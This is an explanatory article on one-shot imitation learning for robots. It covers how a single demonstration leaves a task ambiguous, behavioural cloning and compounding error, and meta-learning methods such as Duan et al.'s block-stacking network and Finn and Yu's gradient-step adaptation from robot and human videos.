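# Learning a task from a single demonstration

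## What one demonstration shows and what it leaves open

One-shot imitation is a problem in robotics and machine learning in which a person demonstrates a task once and a system must then perform it, usually with the objects in new places. The demonstration may be a recording of a robot arm that a person steered by remote control, with every command stored alongside the camera images, or plain video of somebody's hands. Researchers want machines that can learn this way because the usual ways to teach a new skill are slow. Either a programmer writes code for it, or an operator records dozens of examples and an engineer retrains a network on them.

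People who demonstrate a task have a purpose and rarely care about the exact motions that serve it. A machine that repeats the task successfully may have learned that purpose, or something else that happens to give the same result. The difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including in situations nobody showed them.

### Four readings of one recording

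A person takes a mug from the edge of a shelf and sets it on a coaster on the table. This demonstration fits at least four tasks: put the mug at that spot, put the mug on the coaster, put any cup on a coaster, or get the mug off the shelf edge. Suppose that the next morning the mug is back on the shelf edge, the coaster has moved to the far end of the table, and a teacup stands next to it.

| Reading of the demonstration | What a robot does the next morning |
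|---|---|
| Put the mug at this spot | Sets the mug on bare wood, where the coaster used to be |
| Put the mug on the coaster | Carries the mug to the far end of the table and sets it on the coaster |
| Put any cup on a coaster | Lifts the teacup onto the coaster, since it is nearer, and leaves the mug on the shelf |
| Get the mug off the shelf edge | Slides the mug back to the middle of the shelf and ignores the table |

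The teacup is needed to tell from the outcome whether the robot followed "the mug on the coaster" or "any cup on a coaster," because without it both lead to the same motion. If nothing had moved overnight, a robot could act on any of the four interpretations and still end with the mug on the coaster.

Human viewers mostly settle the question from background knowledge that isn't in the video: coasters protect tables, and mugs near edges fall. A statistician could assign probabilities to the readings, given some assumptions about how people choose their actions, but those assumptions would also have to come from outside the video. Ogawara, Takamatsu and colleagues argue in *Extraction of essential interactions through multiple observations of human demonstrations* that a robot learning an everyday manipulation task cannot tell from a single demonstration which interactions between objects are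 essential unless it already knows something about the task. They therefore record several demonstrations and keep the interactions that all of them share. A second mug recording with the coaster elsewhere would rule out "at this spot", but one-shot imitation has only the first recording.

### Copying the actions

Most systems in this field learn a policy, a function from what the system observes to what it does next, nowadays usually a neural network. The simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations is behavioural cloning. Singh, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Task Imitation Learning with Autonomous Improvement*, give its standard form. Take *N* demonstrations, each a series of observations *o* and actions *a* over *T* steps, and adjust the network's weights θ to make this loss as small as possible:

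$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{(o,\,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

The sum runs over every observation-action pair in the *N* demonstrations, and π_θ(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* when it observes *o*. The loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the demonstrator's action at each moment, and it is low when that probability is high. It has no separate term for the coaster or for the demonstrator's reasons. Suppose the mug recording consists of eighty pairs of camera image and hand movement. A network that has memorised the eighty movements, and would replay them wherever the coaster stood, can reach as low a loss as one that locates the coaster and steers towards it.

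Behavioural cloning has a further weakness, which appears even when everybody agrees on the task. The training data cover only the situations that the demonstrator got into. If the robot's gripper drifts a centimetre too close to the shelf, the camera image no longer resembles anything in the data, the next action is more likely to be wrong, and the drift grows. Researchers call this compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let each of *T* steps cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in the situations the expert meets. Then

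$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where *J* is the total expected cost and π* is the expert's policy. The intuition is short. Over *T* steps the chance of leaving the expert's path somewhere is at most *T*ε. After that the policy is in unfamiliar territory, and in the worst case every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*, costs the full 1. With a hundred steps and one error in a thousand, isolated slips would cost 0.1 in total, but the bound allows 10.

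Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's own remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The partly trained policy acts, the expert supplies the correct action for each situation the policy reaches, and the policy trains on the old and new data together. These steps repeat several times. The extra loss then grows roughly as *uT*ε, where *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, *u* is small and the quadratic growth disappears. DAgger needs an expert who remains available to correct the policy. Developers can use it while they prepare a system, but not after a person has recorded one mug video and left.

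According to the review of later theory in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the loss can remove the error's bad dependence on task length when states and actions are discrete. But in continuous control, the usual case with robot arms, the error grows exponentially on some problems and no change to the learning procedure helps.

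Practitioners have settled on action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short run of actions from one observation and executes some or all of them before it looks again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that a policy making fewer decisions has fewer chances to drift. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested this explanation in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), using 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and found it inadequate. A policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did as well as chunking or better. They also found that the demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from the image ten steps earlier. A recorded action is therefore partly a response to something the person saw a moment before, so the loss above already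 simplifies what the person was doing by pairing each action with the image from the same instant.

### Looking for the goal, and doing without the actions

*Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) contrasts behavioural cloning with inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function, a numerical score for situations or actions, that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, and then trains a policy to earn that reward. It is a form of intent inference, which means working out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and avoid, as distinct from what they did. In the mug example, a reward for "mug resting on coaster" stays valid when the coaster moves, whereas the eighty movements memorised by behavioural cloning do not. But rewards for "mug at this spot" and "nothing on the shelf edge" also explain the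 same recording, so the demonstrator's goal remains ambiguous.

Behavioural cloning also needs the demonstrator's actions, which are the *a* in its loss. A video of a person lifting a mug shows fingers, a mug and a table, but no motor commands. Learning from such demonstrations is called imitation from observation, and the system must either recover the missing actions or learn without them.

### The one-shot problem stated formally

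A network cannot learn to interpret camera images from one mug video. The standard answer is meta-learning: train on many tasks, so that a new one needs very little data. Singh and colleagues write the setting down as follows. There is a distribution of tasks, *p*(𝒯), and a set of *M* training tasks from it, each with its own set of demonstrations 𝒟ᵢ. The policy now takes two inputs, the current observation *o* and a demonstration *d*, and becomes π_θ(*a* | *o*, *d*). For each training step, pick a task and two different demonstrations of it. Feed one of them, *d*ₙ, to the policy as the example, and train the policy to predict the actions in the other, *d*ₘ. The full loss adds this up over all tasks, pairs and steps, with *t* marking the step and *m* the demonstration that an action or observation comes from:

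$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\;\sum_{\substack{d_m,\,d_n \in \mathcal{D}_i \\ m \neq n}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t^m \mid o_t^m, d_n)$$

At test time the policy gets one demonstration of a task that was not among the *M* and must perform it from a new starting situation.

How demonstrations are paired in training largely determines what a policy learns to take from an example. If the coaster stands in different places in *d*ₙ and *d*ₘ, a policy that copies coordinates out of the example will predict the wrong actions, and training will steer it away from reading the example as "at this spot". Whether training also separates "the mug" from "any cup" depends on whether some pairs contain a second cup. And if every mug in the training set starts on a shelf edge and finishes on a coaster, the loss doesn't distinguish tidying the mug from rescuing it. *In-Context Learning for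 Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the general point that what a system can learn from a new example depends on the distinctions that its training made available.

"Unseen task" is therefore a loose term. In the block-stacking problem of *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017), each arrangement of blocks into towers counts as a separate task, so a new task is a new arrangement of familiar cubes. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) includes a test built from ten combinations of a place to pick up a bowl and a place to put it down. The policy had seen every place in training, but none of these pairings. In the paper's more demanding drawing test, the policy trains on drawings generated by a program and must then reproduce figures that a person drew by hand.

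### What the task is, where in it one is, and how to do it

Anyone who imitates the mug recording has to decide three things, which are best considered separately because a robot can get one right and another wrong.

The four readings are rival answers to the question of what the task is. *ICLR* (Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a method for imitation from a few examples, was tested in scenes that each allow several tasks besides the intended one, so a robot has to get the task from the demonstration and cannot guess it from the scene alone. Patel and colleagues trained a real robot on three ways of folding laundry, then showed it one demonstration of the fold they wanted. When they demonstrated the fold from the bottom up, the robot managed it in 15 of 25 attempts. In six of the others it folded the right sleeve instead, and in the remaining four one arm began the correct fold while the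 other began a different one. A version of the policy that received a written instruction instead of the demonstration succeeded all 25 times, so the robot could make the fold, and its failures came from misreading the demonstration. Most success rates would have recorded the ten failures without showing their cause, although this was a single training run with very few tasks.

A robot learning from a demonstration has to work out which part of it applies now. Once the gripper holds the mug, the robot no longer needs the reach towards the shelf and needs the part about setting the mug down. If the mug slips, it needs the grasp again. Patel and colleagues found that their drawing policy attended to the demonstration step by step, keeping to the stretch that matched its own progress. When they reset a half-finished drawing to an earlier state, error increased nearly twice as much for an older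 system that uses its whole history of actions as it did for theirs, because that history no longer matched the canvas.

In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut a demonstration into clips at its grasps and releases, and let the language model directing the robot call up the clip for its current step. This raised success on long simulated tasks by up to 12 percentage points. Giving the model the whole video of the same demonstration, or a fixed set of stills from it, raised success by at most 2 points. The whole video contained at least as much information as the clips, so the benefit seems to have come from finding the relevant moment.

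One demonstration leaves open how a robot with a different body can do the task. A person hooks two fingers through the mug's handle, but a gripper with two flat jaws may have to take the mug by the rim, and a short arm may need a different route to the table. Patel and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by recording demonstrations with a handheld gripper. Video of a bare human hand is easier to collect, but the robot's body then differs from the one in the recording. Robot builders separated this problem from the task itself long ago. *Acquiring hand-action models in task and behavior levels by a learning robot* has one model for "what to do" and another for "how to do it".

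A task can't always be separated cleanly from the way a person's body performs it. Huang and colleagues point out that a robot can put an object in the correct place and still fail if the task required holding it by the handle. If the person in the mug video used the handle because the mug was hot, the grip is part of the task and the robot should keep it. But the robot should not copy the grip if the person used it only because that is how human fingers pick up mugs. The robot therefore needs some idea of what a motion was for before it can decide how much of the motion to change for its own body.

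### What the word "one" counts

"One demonstration" counts only the data for the new task. In the simulated drawing experiment, Patel and colleagues first trained on 2,000 other drawing tasks with five demonstrations each, or 10,000 demonstrations in total. For the real whiteboard, they used 5,800 demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues trained on 75 tasks from one simulated benchmark, with up to 50 demonstrations per task. When Patel and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the number of demonstrations per task separately, they found that more demonstrations of the same tasks were a poor substitute for more tasks.

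Systems that need no training of their own still rely on models that other people have trained. Bao and colleagues add their video tool to GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra directs a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers had already trained that network further on tasks from the same benchmark family as the test. The combination solved 92.6% of the test episodes without any demonstration video and 96.5% with one video per task. The demonstration therefore accounts for about four points of the score, though the exact gap should be treated with some caution because the two figures come from separate runs with different numbers of episodes. A high success rate after one demonstration may owe little to the demonstration. To measure its contribution, one has to test the system again without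 it, or with a demonstration of something else.

The term "one-shot" also doesn't specify where a system stores what it learns. Some systems use the single demonstration to adjust the network's weights. Others put it in the network's input and leave the weights unchanged, which is called in-context learning. Huang and colleagues count both as one-shot because the term describes only the amount of teaching.

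### Robots that learn by watching

Researchers were trying to teach robots from a single demonstration before they used neural networks to do it. Kuniyoshi, Inoue and Inaba (1991), in a Japanese paper on the real-time visual recognition of human demonstrations, described "Teaching by Showing". A person performs an assembly task by hand in front of stereo cameras, and the system turns the images into a symbolic description of the actions and then into commands for a robot arm. *Learning by Watching*, which Kuniyoshi and colleagues published three years later, is usually cited as an origin of the field. Its system watched a person assemble blocks, divided the continuous performance into separate operations and identified each as it happened. It then determined how the operations depended on one another and arranged them into a hierarchical plan. In another workspace, with the blocks in a different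 initial state, the robot filled in the plan's details to match the new conditions and reached an equivalent goal.

The phrase "equivalent goal" already refers to intent. The robot was supposed to reproduce a result rather than a movement, and in the block experiments it did. But the designers had already made the hardest decision by building the system around models and symbols for assembly, so it would presumably represent any task as assembly. It had no way to represent that a person moved a block because it was about to fall. When researchers returned to the problem with neural networks in 2017, they again started with blocks on a table, but this time the network had to learn how to represent tasks from pairs of demonstrations.

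## Stacking blocks after one demonstration

Yan Duan and seven colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI introduced the name "one-shot imitation learning" in 2017. In *One-Shot Imitation Learning* they train a network to control a simulated robot arm that stacks lettered cubes into towers. A string of letters identifies each task. For example, "ab cd" means two towers, with A on B and C on D, while "abcd" means a single tower with A at the top. The paper measures a task's length in stages, one for each cube the arm has to put on another, so "ab cd" has two stages and "abcd" has three.

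### Training on pairs of demonstrations

Training uses the pairing scheme described above. For the task "ab cd", the network receives one recording as the example, plus the positions of the blocks at a single moment in a second performance, which began with the blocks elsewhere on the table. It has to predict the command the arm received at that moment. Replaying the example fails because the blocks have moved, as the coaster had. Ignoring the example also fails, because the four blocks could be stacked in several ways. To predict well, the network has to work out from the example which block goes where, then find those blocks in the new scene.

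The network uses what happened in the demonstration but ignores the recorded arm commands, so whoever demonstrates a new task doesn't have to supply any. It needs the exact position of every block at every moment. Its input is a list of coordinates relative to the gripper, plus two numbers for whether the gripper is open or closed, with no camera images.

Duan and colleagues used 140 tasks for training and another 43 for testing, each with between 2 and 10 blocks. A hand-written script performed every training task 1,000 times, for a total of 140,000 demonstrations. The team added noise to the script's commands, which repeatedly knocked it off course and forced it to recover. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Robots that learn* (2017), a network trained without this noise usually failed to complete the stacking. Adding noise is a simple remedy for compounding error, since the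 data then includes off-course situations that a perfect demonstrator never gets into. With this data, plain behavioural cloning did about as well as DAgger, which needs an expert available during training.

### From the recording to the next movement

Recordings vary in length and scenes vary in the number of blocks, but a network's final layers need an input of fixed size. Duan and colleagues solve this with soft attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes afresh each time:

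$$w_i = v^\top \tanh(q + c_i), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}\; m_i$$

The items *i* are either moments in the recording or blocks on the table. Each has a description *c*ᵢ and a content *m*ᵢ, such as a block's coordinates. The query *q* encodes what the network currently needs, and *v* is a set of learned parameters. When one item scores far above the rest, the output is nearly identical to that item's content. For example, if block C gets 97% of the weight, the average position is almost exactly C's.

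Suppose the demonstration shows block A going onto block B and then block C onto block D, over 1,000 time steps. In the new scene, the arm has already put A on B, and its gripper is open and empty. Three modules use the demonstration and the current state of the scene to produce the arm's next command.

The *demonstration network* processes the recording. During training, it first discards a random 95% of the time steps, leaving 50, because whole recordings would take too much time and memory. The paper calls this temporal dropout. For each block at each remaining time step, the network computes 64 numbers that combine the block's own position with the positions of other blocks and with what happened shortly before. At test time, the system draws ten thinned-out copies of the recording and averages the resulting action probabilities. This helps most on short tasks, where one random draw can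 easily miss the few time steps in which the blocks are already stacked. On one-stage tasks, using ten copies instead of one raised the success rate from 91.9% to 99.1%.

The *context network* forms a query from the current scene and uses it to weight the 50 moments of the recording. When A is on B and the gripper is empty, most of the weight should fall on the moments after the first tower was completed and before C was lifted. The information from those moments identifies C as the next block to move. A second round of attention, over the blocks in the current scene, then puts most of its weight on C and returns C's current coordinates.

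The *manipulation network* is a small standard network that chooses the arm's command. Even with ten blocks on the table, it receives only 14 numbers, two for the gripper and twelve for four weighted averages of block positions. Here the numbers show that the gripper is open and where C is, so the arm moves towards C. Once the gripper has closed on C, the scene matches a later part of the recording, the weight shifts to D, and the arm carries C to D.

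Duan and colleagues checked this account by plotting the attention weights during one run of a ten-block task, "ab cde fg hij". The weight over the recording was concentrated in roughly six places, and the task has six stages, although nobody had marked the stages for the network. The network mostly attended to one block at a time, presumably the source (the block to pick up) while reaching and the target (the block to put it on) while placing. The researchers had expected it to track both at once.

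In this design, the recording affects the arm only through the weights on the blocks, so the demonstrator's speed, route or grip can have almost no effect. The designers decided before training that a demonstration should convey which block to go to next. They also made the blocks interchangeable by using the same network parameters to process each one. A network trained on "abcd" and no other ordering of that tower built all 24 orderings with success rates between 82% and 95%, including 83% for the ordering it had trained on.

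### How often it worked

For each test task, the team ran the policy from 100 starting layouts, each time with a different new demonstration. They compared versions of the policy that received the full demonstration, only the last frame of each stage ("snapshots"), or only the final frame, which shows the finished towers. They trained all three versions in the table with DAgger.

| Stages in the test task | Script that made the demonstrations | Full demonstration | Snapshots | Final frame only |
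|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8% | 94.9% | 92.8% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 65.9% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 51.9% |
| 6 | 49.4% | 50.6% | 42.6% | 35.9% |
| 7 | 46.5% | 36.5% | 32.8% | 32.0% |
| 8 | 29.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 20.0% |

The network should be judged against the script's own scores, and with the full demonstration it practically equals them up to six stages. It also does almost as well on new tasks, scoring 51.5% on training tasks and 50.6% on test tasks at six stages. Differences in the bottom row mean little. Its whole-number percentages would fit a single task tried 100 times, in which case each figure could easily be off by several points.

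Most failures came from clumsy handling. Across all six-stage tasks, 36.4% of runs ended in a mistake that the arm could not undo, such as shaking a block off the table. Another 7.3% ran out of time, and only 0.5% ended with the wrong layout. The authors watched the videos and found that even most of the wrong layouts were handling accidents. The network seldom seems to have mistaken which towers to build, although the true rate of misreading the demonstration may be somewhat higher, because a run that ends with a block on the floor stops before the network can make a later wrong choice.

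OpenAI also ran the system on a physical robot. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset demonstrates the task by stacking virtual blocks, and a separate vision network, trained only on simulated images, locates the real blocks. The imitation network could follow these human demonstrations although it had trained only on demonstrations generated by a script. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a success rate for the real arm. *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (2017) instead worked from raw camera pixels and adapted the network's weights to the demonstration.

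### Why the final frame was enough in one experiment and not in the other

In block stacking, the final frame of a demonstration shows the finished towers and so fully specifies the task. Yet on tasks of five to seven stages, the network did worse with only that frame than with the full recording. Duan and colleagues suggest that a network with only the final frame may struggle to work out which block to stack first. The full recording shows which block to stack at every step.

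The breakdown of failures supports them in part. Wrong layouts rose from 0.5% of six-stage runs with the full demonstration to 4.3% with only the final frame, and here the videos did show some wrong choices. But handling mistakes rose by more, from 36.4% to 45.5%. Indecision might explain some of these too, though the paper doesn't test this. If soft attention splits its weight between two blocks, the average position lies in the empty space between them, and an arm heading there could knock something over.

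Snapshots also performed worse than the full recording, although the authors had expected them to do best. They suspect temporal dropout is responsible. Each training round uses a different 5% of the frames, so the network effectively trains on many versions of every recording and is less likely to memorise any one of them.

The paper's appendix describes a simpler experiment with the opposite result. A point on a plane with two to ten landmarks has to move to the landmark reached in the demonstration, after all the landmarks have changed places. One network read the demonstration from start to finish and kept a running summary. A second did the same but used the summary to put attention weights on the landmarks. A third also used attention but received only the final frame. With ten landmarks and new demonstrations, the three networks succeeded in 50.5%, 85.9% and 100% of runs, respectively.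 On demonstrations and starting positions from training, they scored 91.9%, 100% and 100%, so the two networks that read the whole path had partly memorised their training data. *Meta Learning for Control* (Duan, 2017), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, reports a training set of 10,000 demonstrations for each number of landmarks.

The results differ because the path carries different information in each task. A reaching demonstration ends with the point on its landmark, and the earlier frames add only irrelevant details that the network could memorise, such as the starting position and the wobbles along the way. In stacking, the path shows which block comes next. Someone who gives the network only the final frame has also already decided that the end result is what the demonstrator cared about. The researchers made that decision in the landmark experiment, and they were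 right because they had designed the task.

A block-stacking run succeeds if the towers are right, whatever order they were built in, and the final frame shows the towers as well as the full demonstration does. The advantage of the full demonstration therefore has little to do with the goal and comes from showing a procedure to follow. Huang, Nair and colleagues (2018) point out in *Neural Task Graphs* that a single demonstration cannot show which steps could be swapped without affecting the outcome. Their system learns which steps can be swapped from training tasks with several recordings each, then adds the missing alternatives to the order it has watched.

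Huang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Relaxation of Symbolic Planner for One-Shot Imitation Learning*, take only the goal from the demonstration. A network converts the final layout into statements such as "A is on B", and a planner works out the steps. On towers of eight blocks, this method beat the policy from *Neural Task Graphs*, which learns the order of steps from demonstrations. So the end state can be enough for stacking if the system gets the order from another source, in this case hand-written rules for when the arm may move a block and what changes when it does.

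### What the choice of tasks had already settled

Duan and colleagues write in their introduction that demonstrations can "unambiguously communicate essentially any manipulation task". In their conclusion, they say they want to let the network use several demonstrations when one "does not fully resolve ambiguity in the objective". The second statement is safer, and the experiments don't contradict it, because they contain hardly any ambiguity for a demonstration to resolve.

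Someone who knew nothing about the set-up and watched A go onto B and C onto D could reasonably think the goal was to build towers at those two spots, to pair up the blocks in any way, or to clear A and C off the tabletop. Training removes this ambiguity for the network. OpenAI explains that the two demonstrations in each training pair build the same towers in the same order from different starting positions. The network therefore learns to copy the towers and their order, and to ignore where the towers stand relative to one another. If both demonstrations in each pair had also arranged the towers the same way on the table, the same training method could have taught it to copy the arrangement too.

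The training pairs teach the network to copy the order of the demonstrated steps, although the success criterion ignores that order. *Neural Task Programming* (Xu, Nair and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes changes in the order of steps towards the same result from changes in the end condition. Duan and colleagues' success rates cannot show whether their network would still work towards the goal if the demonstrated order became impossible, for instance because another block was in the way.

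The narrow task family also affects what "unseen" means here. *Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) trains on the same kind of pairs, as do much larger robot models since then, but it counts similar tasks as "variations" of a single task. Moving one of four objects into one of four bins, for example, is one task with 16 variations. It classes the earlier work on one-shot imitation as tests on a single task. By that definition, the 43 test tasks are new variations of block stacking, and results on them don't show whether the method could learn sweeping or pouring from a demonstration.

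OpenAI says the network processes a demonstration "to infer the intent of the task". That is accurate in a limited sense within this family of tasks, since the network works out which block goes on which and in what order. Duan is more careful in the thesis, warning that a very restrictive set of tasks can make a meta-learning problem too easy. Duan also leaves imperfect demonstrations for future work, since a system would have to infer the underlying objective from them and then do better than the demonstrator. The stacking network received only successful demonstrations, so the demonstrator's result always matched the intended one.

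## Adapting a robot's network with one gradient step

Duan and colleagues gave their stacking network the demonstration as an input and kept its weights fixed. The same year, in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, Chelsea Finn, Tianhe Yu and three colleagues used the demonstration to change the network's weights instead of giving it to the network as an input. Their network maps the robot's current camera image and arm position to a command. To teach it a new task, they take only one or a few steps of gradient descent, all on the same demonstration. Each step shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces an error.

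One demonstration is far too little for a network with ordinary starting weights. In *One-shot imitation from watching videos*, Yu and Finn (2018) cite earlier work in which a robot needed 200 demonstrations to learn to reach for a single fixed object from camera images. Their method, meta-imitation learning, uses its training phase to find starting weights from which one demonstration is enough.

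### One round of training

Training again needs at least two demonstrations of each task. Let θ be the starting weights, *f*_θ(*o*) the command the network produces from observation *o*, and *d*ₙ and *d*ₘ two demonstrations of task *i*. The first demonstration produces adapted weights θ′ᵢ, with α as the step size:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta, d_n), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta, d) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert f_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

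The second demonstration supplies the loss that training minimises:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}(\theta_i', d_m)$$

This sum measures the errors of the adapted weights, but training adjusts the starting weights. In the real-robot experiment, where the arm has to put an object it is holding into one of three containers, a round goes like this:

1. Pick twelve tasks, for example "put the held toy in the red bowl", and two demonstrations of each with the containers in different places.
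2. Run the network on the images from the first demonstration, compare its commands with the recorded ones, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. This gives twelve adapted networks, one per task.
3. Run each adapted network on the images from the second demonstration of its task and measure the error.
4. Work out how a small change in the starting weights would have altered the total error in step 3, and change them accordingly. Discard the adapted networks.

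Step 4 has to take the adjustment in step 2 into account, so it requires the gradient of a gradient. The general procedure is called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), and researchers had already used it for image recognition. When somebody demonstrates a new task, only step 2 is needed. Finn and colleagues made one adjustment in simulation and five on the real robot, so "one gradient step" is accurate only for the simulated experiments.

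### What the starting weights contribute

Suppose a red container stands at position +1 and a blue one at −1, and a policy computes its target position as *w* × (red position) + (1 − *w*) × (blue position). With *w* = 0.5, the target is 0, halfway between them. The demonstrator goes to the red container. The squared error is (2*w* − 2)², its slope at *w* = 0.5 is −4, and one gradient step with α = 0.125 raises *w* to 1. If the containers then swap places, the target becomes −1, where the red one now stands.

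Suppose the network also has a second adjustable number, *c*, which shifts the aim by a fixed distance. Raising *c* also reduces the error on the demonstration, but the robot then learns "go right", which is like learning "put the mug at this spot". An ordinary gradient step would change both numbers, since nothing in the demonstration favours one over the other. The second demonstration favours changing only the first number, because the containers have moved and any change in *c* now adds to the error. In a deep network, the starting weights determine how strongly a gradient step affects each part of the behaviour, so meta-training can find starting weights for which the step mostly changes which object the arm goes to.

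The starting weights encode what the training tasks have in common, such as how to approach a container. They also make it easy for one demonstration to change the aspects of the behaviour that differed between those tasks.

### Making it work from camera images

Finn and colleagues needed several additions to the basic method. One gives the network two alternative final layers, or "heads". The first is for computing the adjustment and the second for controlling the robot. If *y*ₜ stands for the values in the last hidden layer, the loss on the demonstration becomes

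$$\mathcal{L}^*(\theta, d_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert W y_t + b - a_t \rVert^2$$

Training chooses *W* and *b* along with the starting weights. The resulting gradient has to improve the adapted policy, even if *W* and *b* predict the demonstrator's commands poorly. In effect, the network learns part of its own loss function. Learning the loss this way raised success in simulated pushing from 80.6% to 85.8%. It also offers a way to learn from video alone, by deleting *a*ₜ from the formula and training *W* and *b* to produce a useful gradient without it.

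The researchers also attach a short vector of learned numbers, *z*, to the input *x* of a hidden layer, so that the layer computes *W*₁*x* + *W*₂*z* + *b*. Since *z* is the same for every image, *W*₂*z* + *b* is a constant that the bias *b* could supply alone, but adding *z* changes the effect of a gradient step. If *z* and *b* start at zero, the constant changes by −α(*W*₂*W*₂ᵀ + *I*)*g* instead of −α*g*, where α is the step size, *g* is the gradient of the loss at that layer, and *I* is the identity matrix. Training can then use *W*₂ to control how far and in what direction the constant moves. In a simulated reaching task, adding *z* made results more consistent across training sets of different sizes.

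For the real robot, the network was also trained to predict the target container's position from the first image, and it passed this prediction to its later layers. This built in the assumption that the demonstration identifies a place to go.

### Pushing and placing

In the simulated pushing experiment, an arm must push one of two objects onto a red mark. Finn and colleagues trained on 9,200 demonstrations with 105 object shapes and tested on 11 new shapes, in 74 tasks with six trials each. They compared their method with a recurrent network that takes the demonstration as input, as one of Duan and colleagues' designs does, and with a network that receives only the demonstration's final image.

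| Information in the demonstration | Gradient step | Recurrent network | Final image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, arm positions and commands | 85.8% | 78.4% | not applicable |
| Video and arm positions | 72.5% | 37.6% | 58.1% |
| Video | 66.4% | 34.2% | 57.0% |

The recorded commands help. Finn and colleagues suspect that the full demonstration also carries information about the object's mass and friction, which a final image cannot show, but they don't test this separately.

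The real placing task used 1,293 teleoperated demonstrations, with about 100 objects and eight arrangements per task, which implies roughly 160 tasks. With new objects, the adapted policy put the held item on the right container in 90% of trials, or 68.3% when it received only the video. Both comparison networks scored 25%, no better than picking one of the three containers at random. The appendix mentions 72 trials, but 90% and 68.3% correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 60, so the exact count is uncertain. A hand-coded command opened the gripper at the end of every run, so the policy had to find and reach the container but not decide when to let go.

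These comparisons mainly show that the gradient method needs less data. Finn and colleagues say it is unsurprising that the networks that take the demonstration as input scored poorly, since earlier work had trained such networks on at least 10,000 demonstrations.

### Learning from a video of a person

In the 2017 experiments, a robot arm performed every demonstration, even when the policy received only the video. *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning* (Yu, Finn and colleagues, 2018) used videos of a person demonstrating the task by hand instead. A human video contains no robot commands to compare with the network's output, and a person's movements would not correspond directly to a robot's.

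They therefore use a second, smaller network as the loss. It takes the main network's internal values over the whole video and returns a single number. With *d*ʰ for the human video, *d*ʳ for a robot demonstration of the same task and ψ for the weights of the loss network, the method is

$$\phi = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\psi(\theta, d^h), \qquad \min_{\theta,\,\psi} \sum \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\phi, d^r)$$

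where 𝓛_BC is the behavioural cloning loss and the sum covers the training tasks and their human videos. Nobody specifies what the number should measure. During training, the adapted policy φ has to reproduce the commands in a robot demonstration, and training adjusts both networks until a gradient step on the human video leads to the right commands. After training, a new task needs only the human video.

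The loss network combines several neighbouring frames because a single image of a hand between two objects may not show which one the hand is moving toward. The simpler loss from 2017 handles each frame separately. On a simulated pushing task with no human involved, the new loss raised the success rate from 66.4% to 80.6%.

For the main experiments on a PR2 robot, Yu and colleagues collected 1,293 robot demonstrations of placing, 640 of pushing and 1,008 of picking up and placing, with an equal number of human videos for each task. They tested with a new human demonstrator and 15, 12 and 15 new objects respectively, recording one video per object and running three trials.

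| Method | Placing | Pushing | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network reading the video | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| Final image only | 36.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient step, frame-by-frame loss | 76.7% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Gradient step, loss across frames | 93.8% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

The method also reached 77.8% at placing on a Sawyer, a different robot arm.

In these tests the human videos came from the robot's own camera position. Yu and colleagues then used a phone to film people pushing objects in another room, on ten different table surfaces, and retrained the network. With new objects on a familiar surface, the robot succeeded in 27 of 33 trials. On two new surfaces it succeeded in 22 and 24. It chose the wrong object once on the familiar surface, and 5 and 4 times on the new ones. It chose the right object but failed to push it properly about equally often on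 all three surfaces (5, 6 and 5 times). The numbers are small, but they suggest that the new backgrounds made the video harder to interpret without affecting the robot's pushing skill. The phone's viewpoint differed from the robot's but was the same in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't test videos filmed from an unfamiliar angle.

### What the gradient step infers

Yu and colleagues write that the learned loss should capture "the intention of the human and the task-relevant objects". Their results support the part about objects much better than the part about intention. They trained separate networks for placing, pushing and pick-and-place, so no network had to identify which kind of action the person was performing. Each had to identify which object to act on and, for pick-and-place, which container to use. They acknowledge that the experiments don't show a robot learning an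 entirely new motion from one video.

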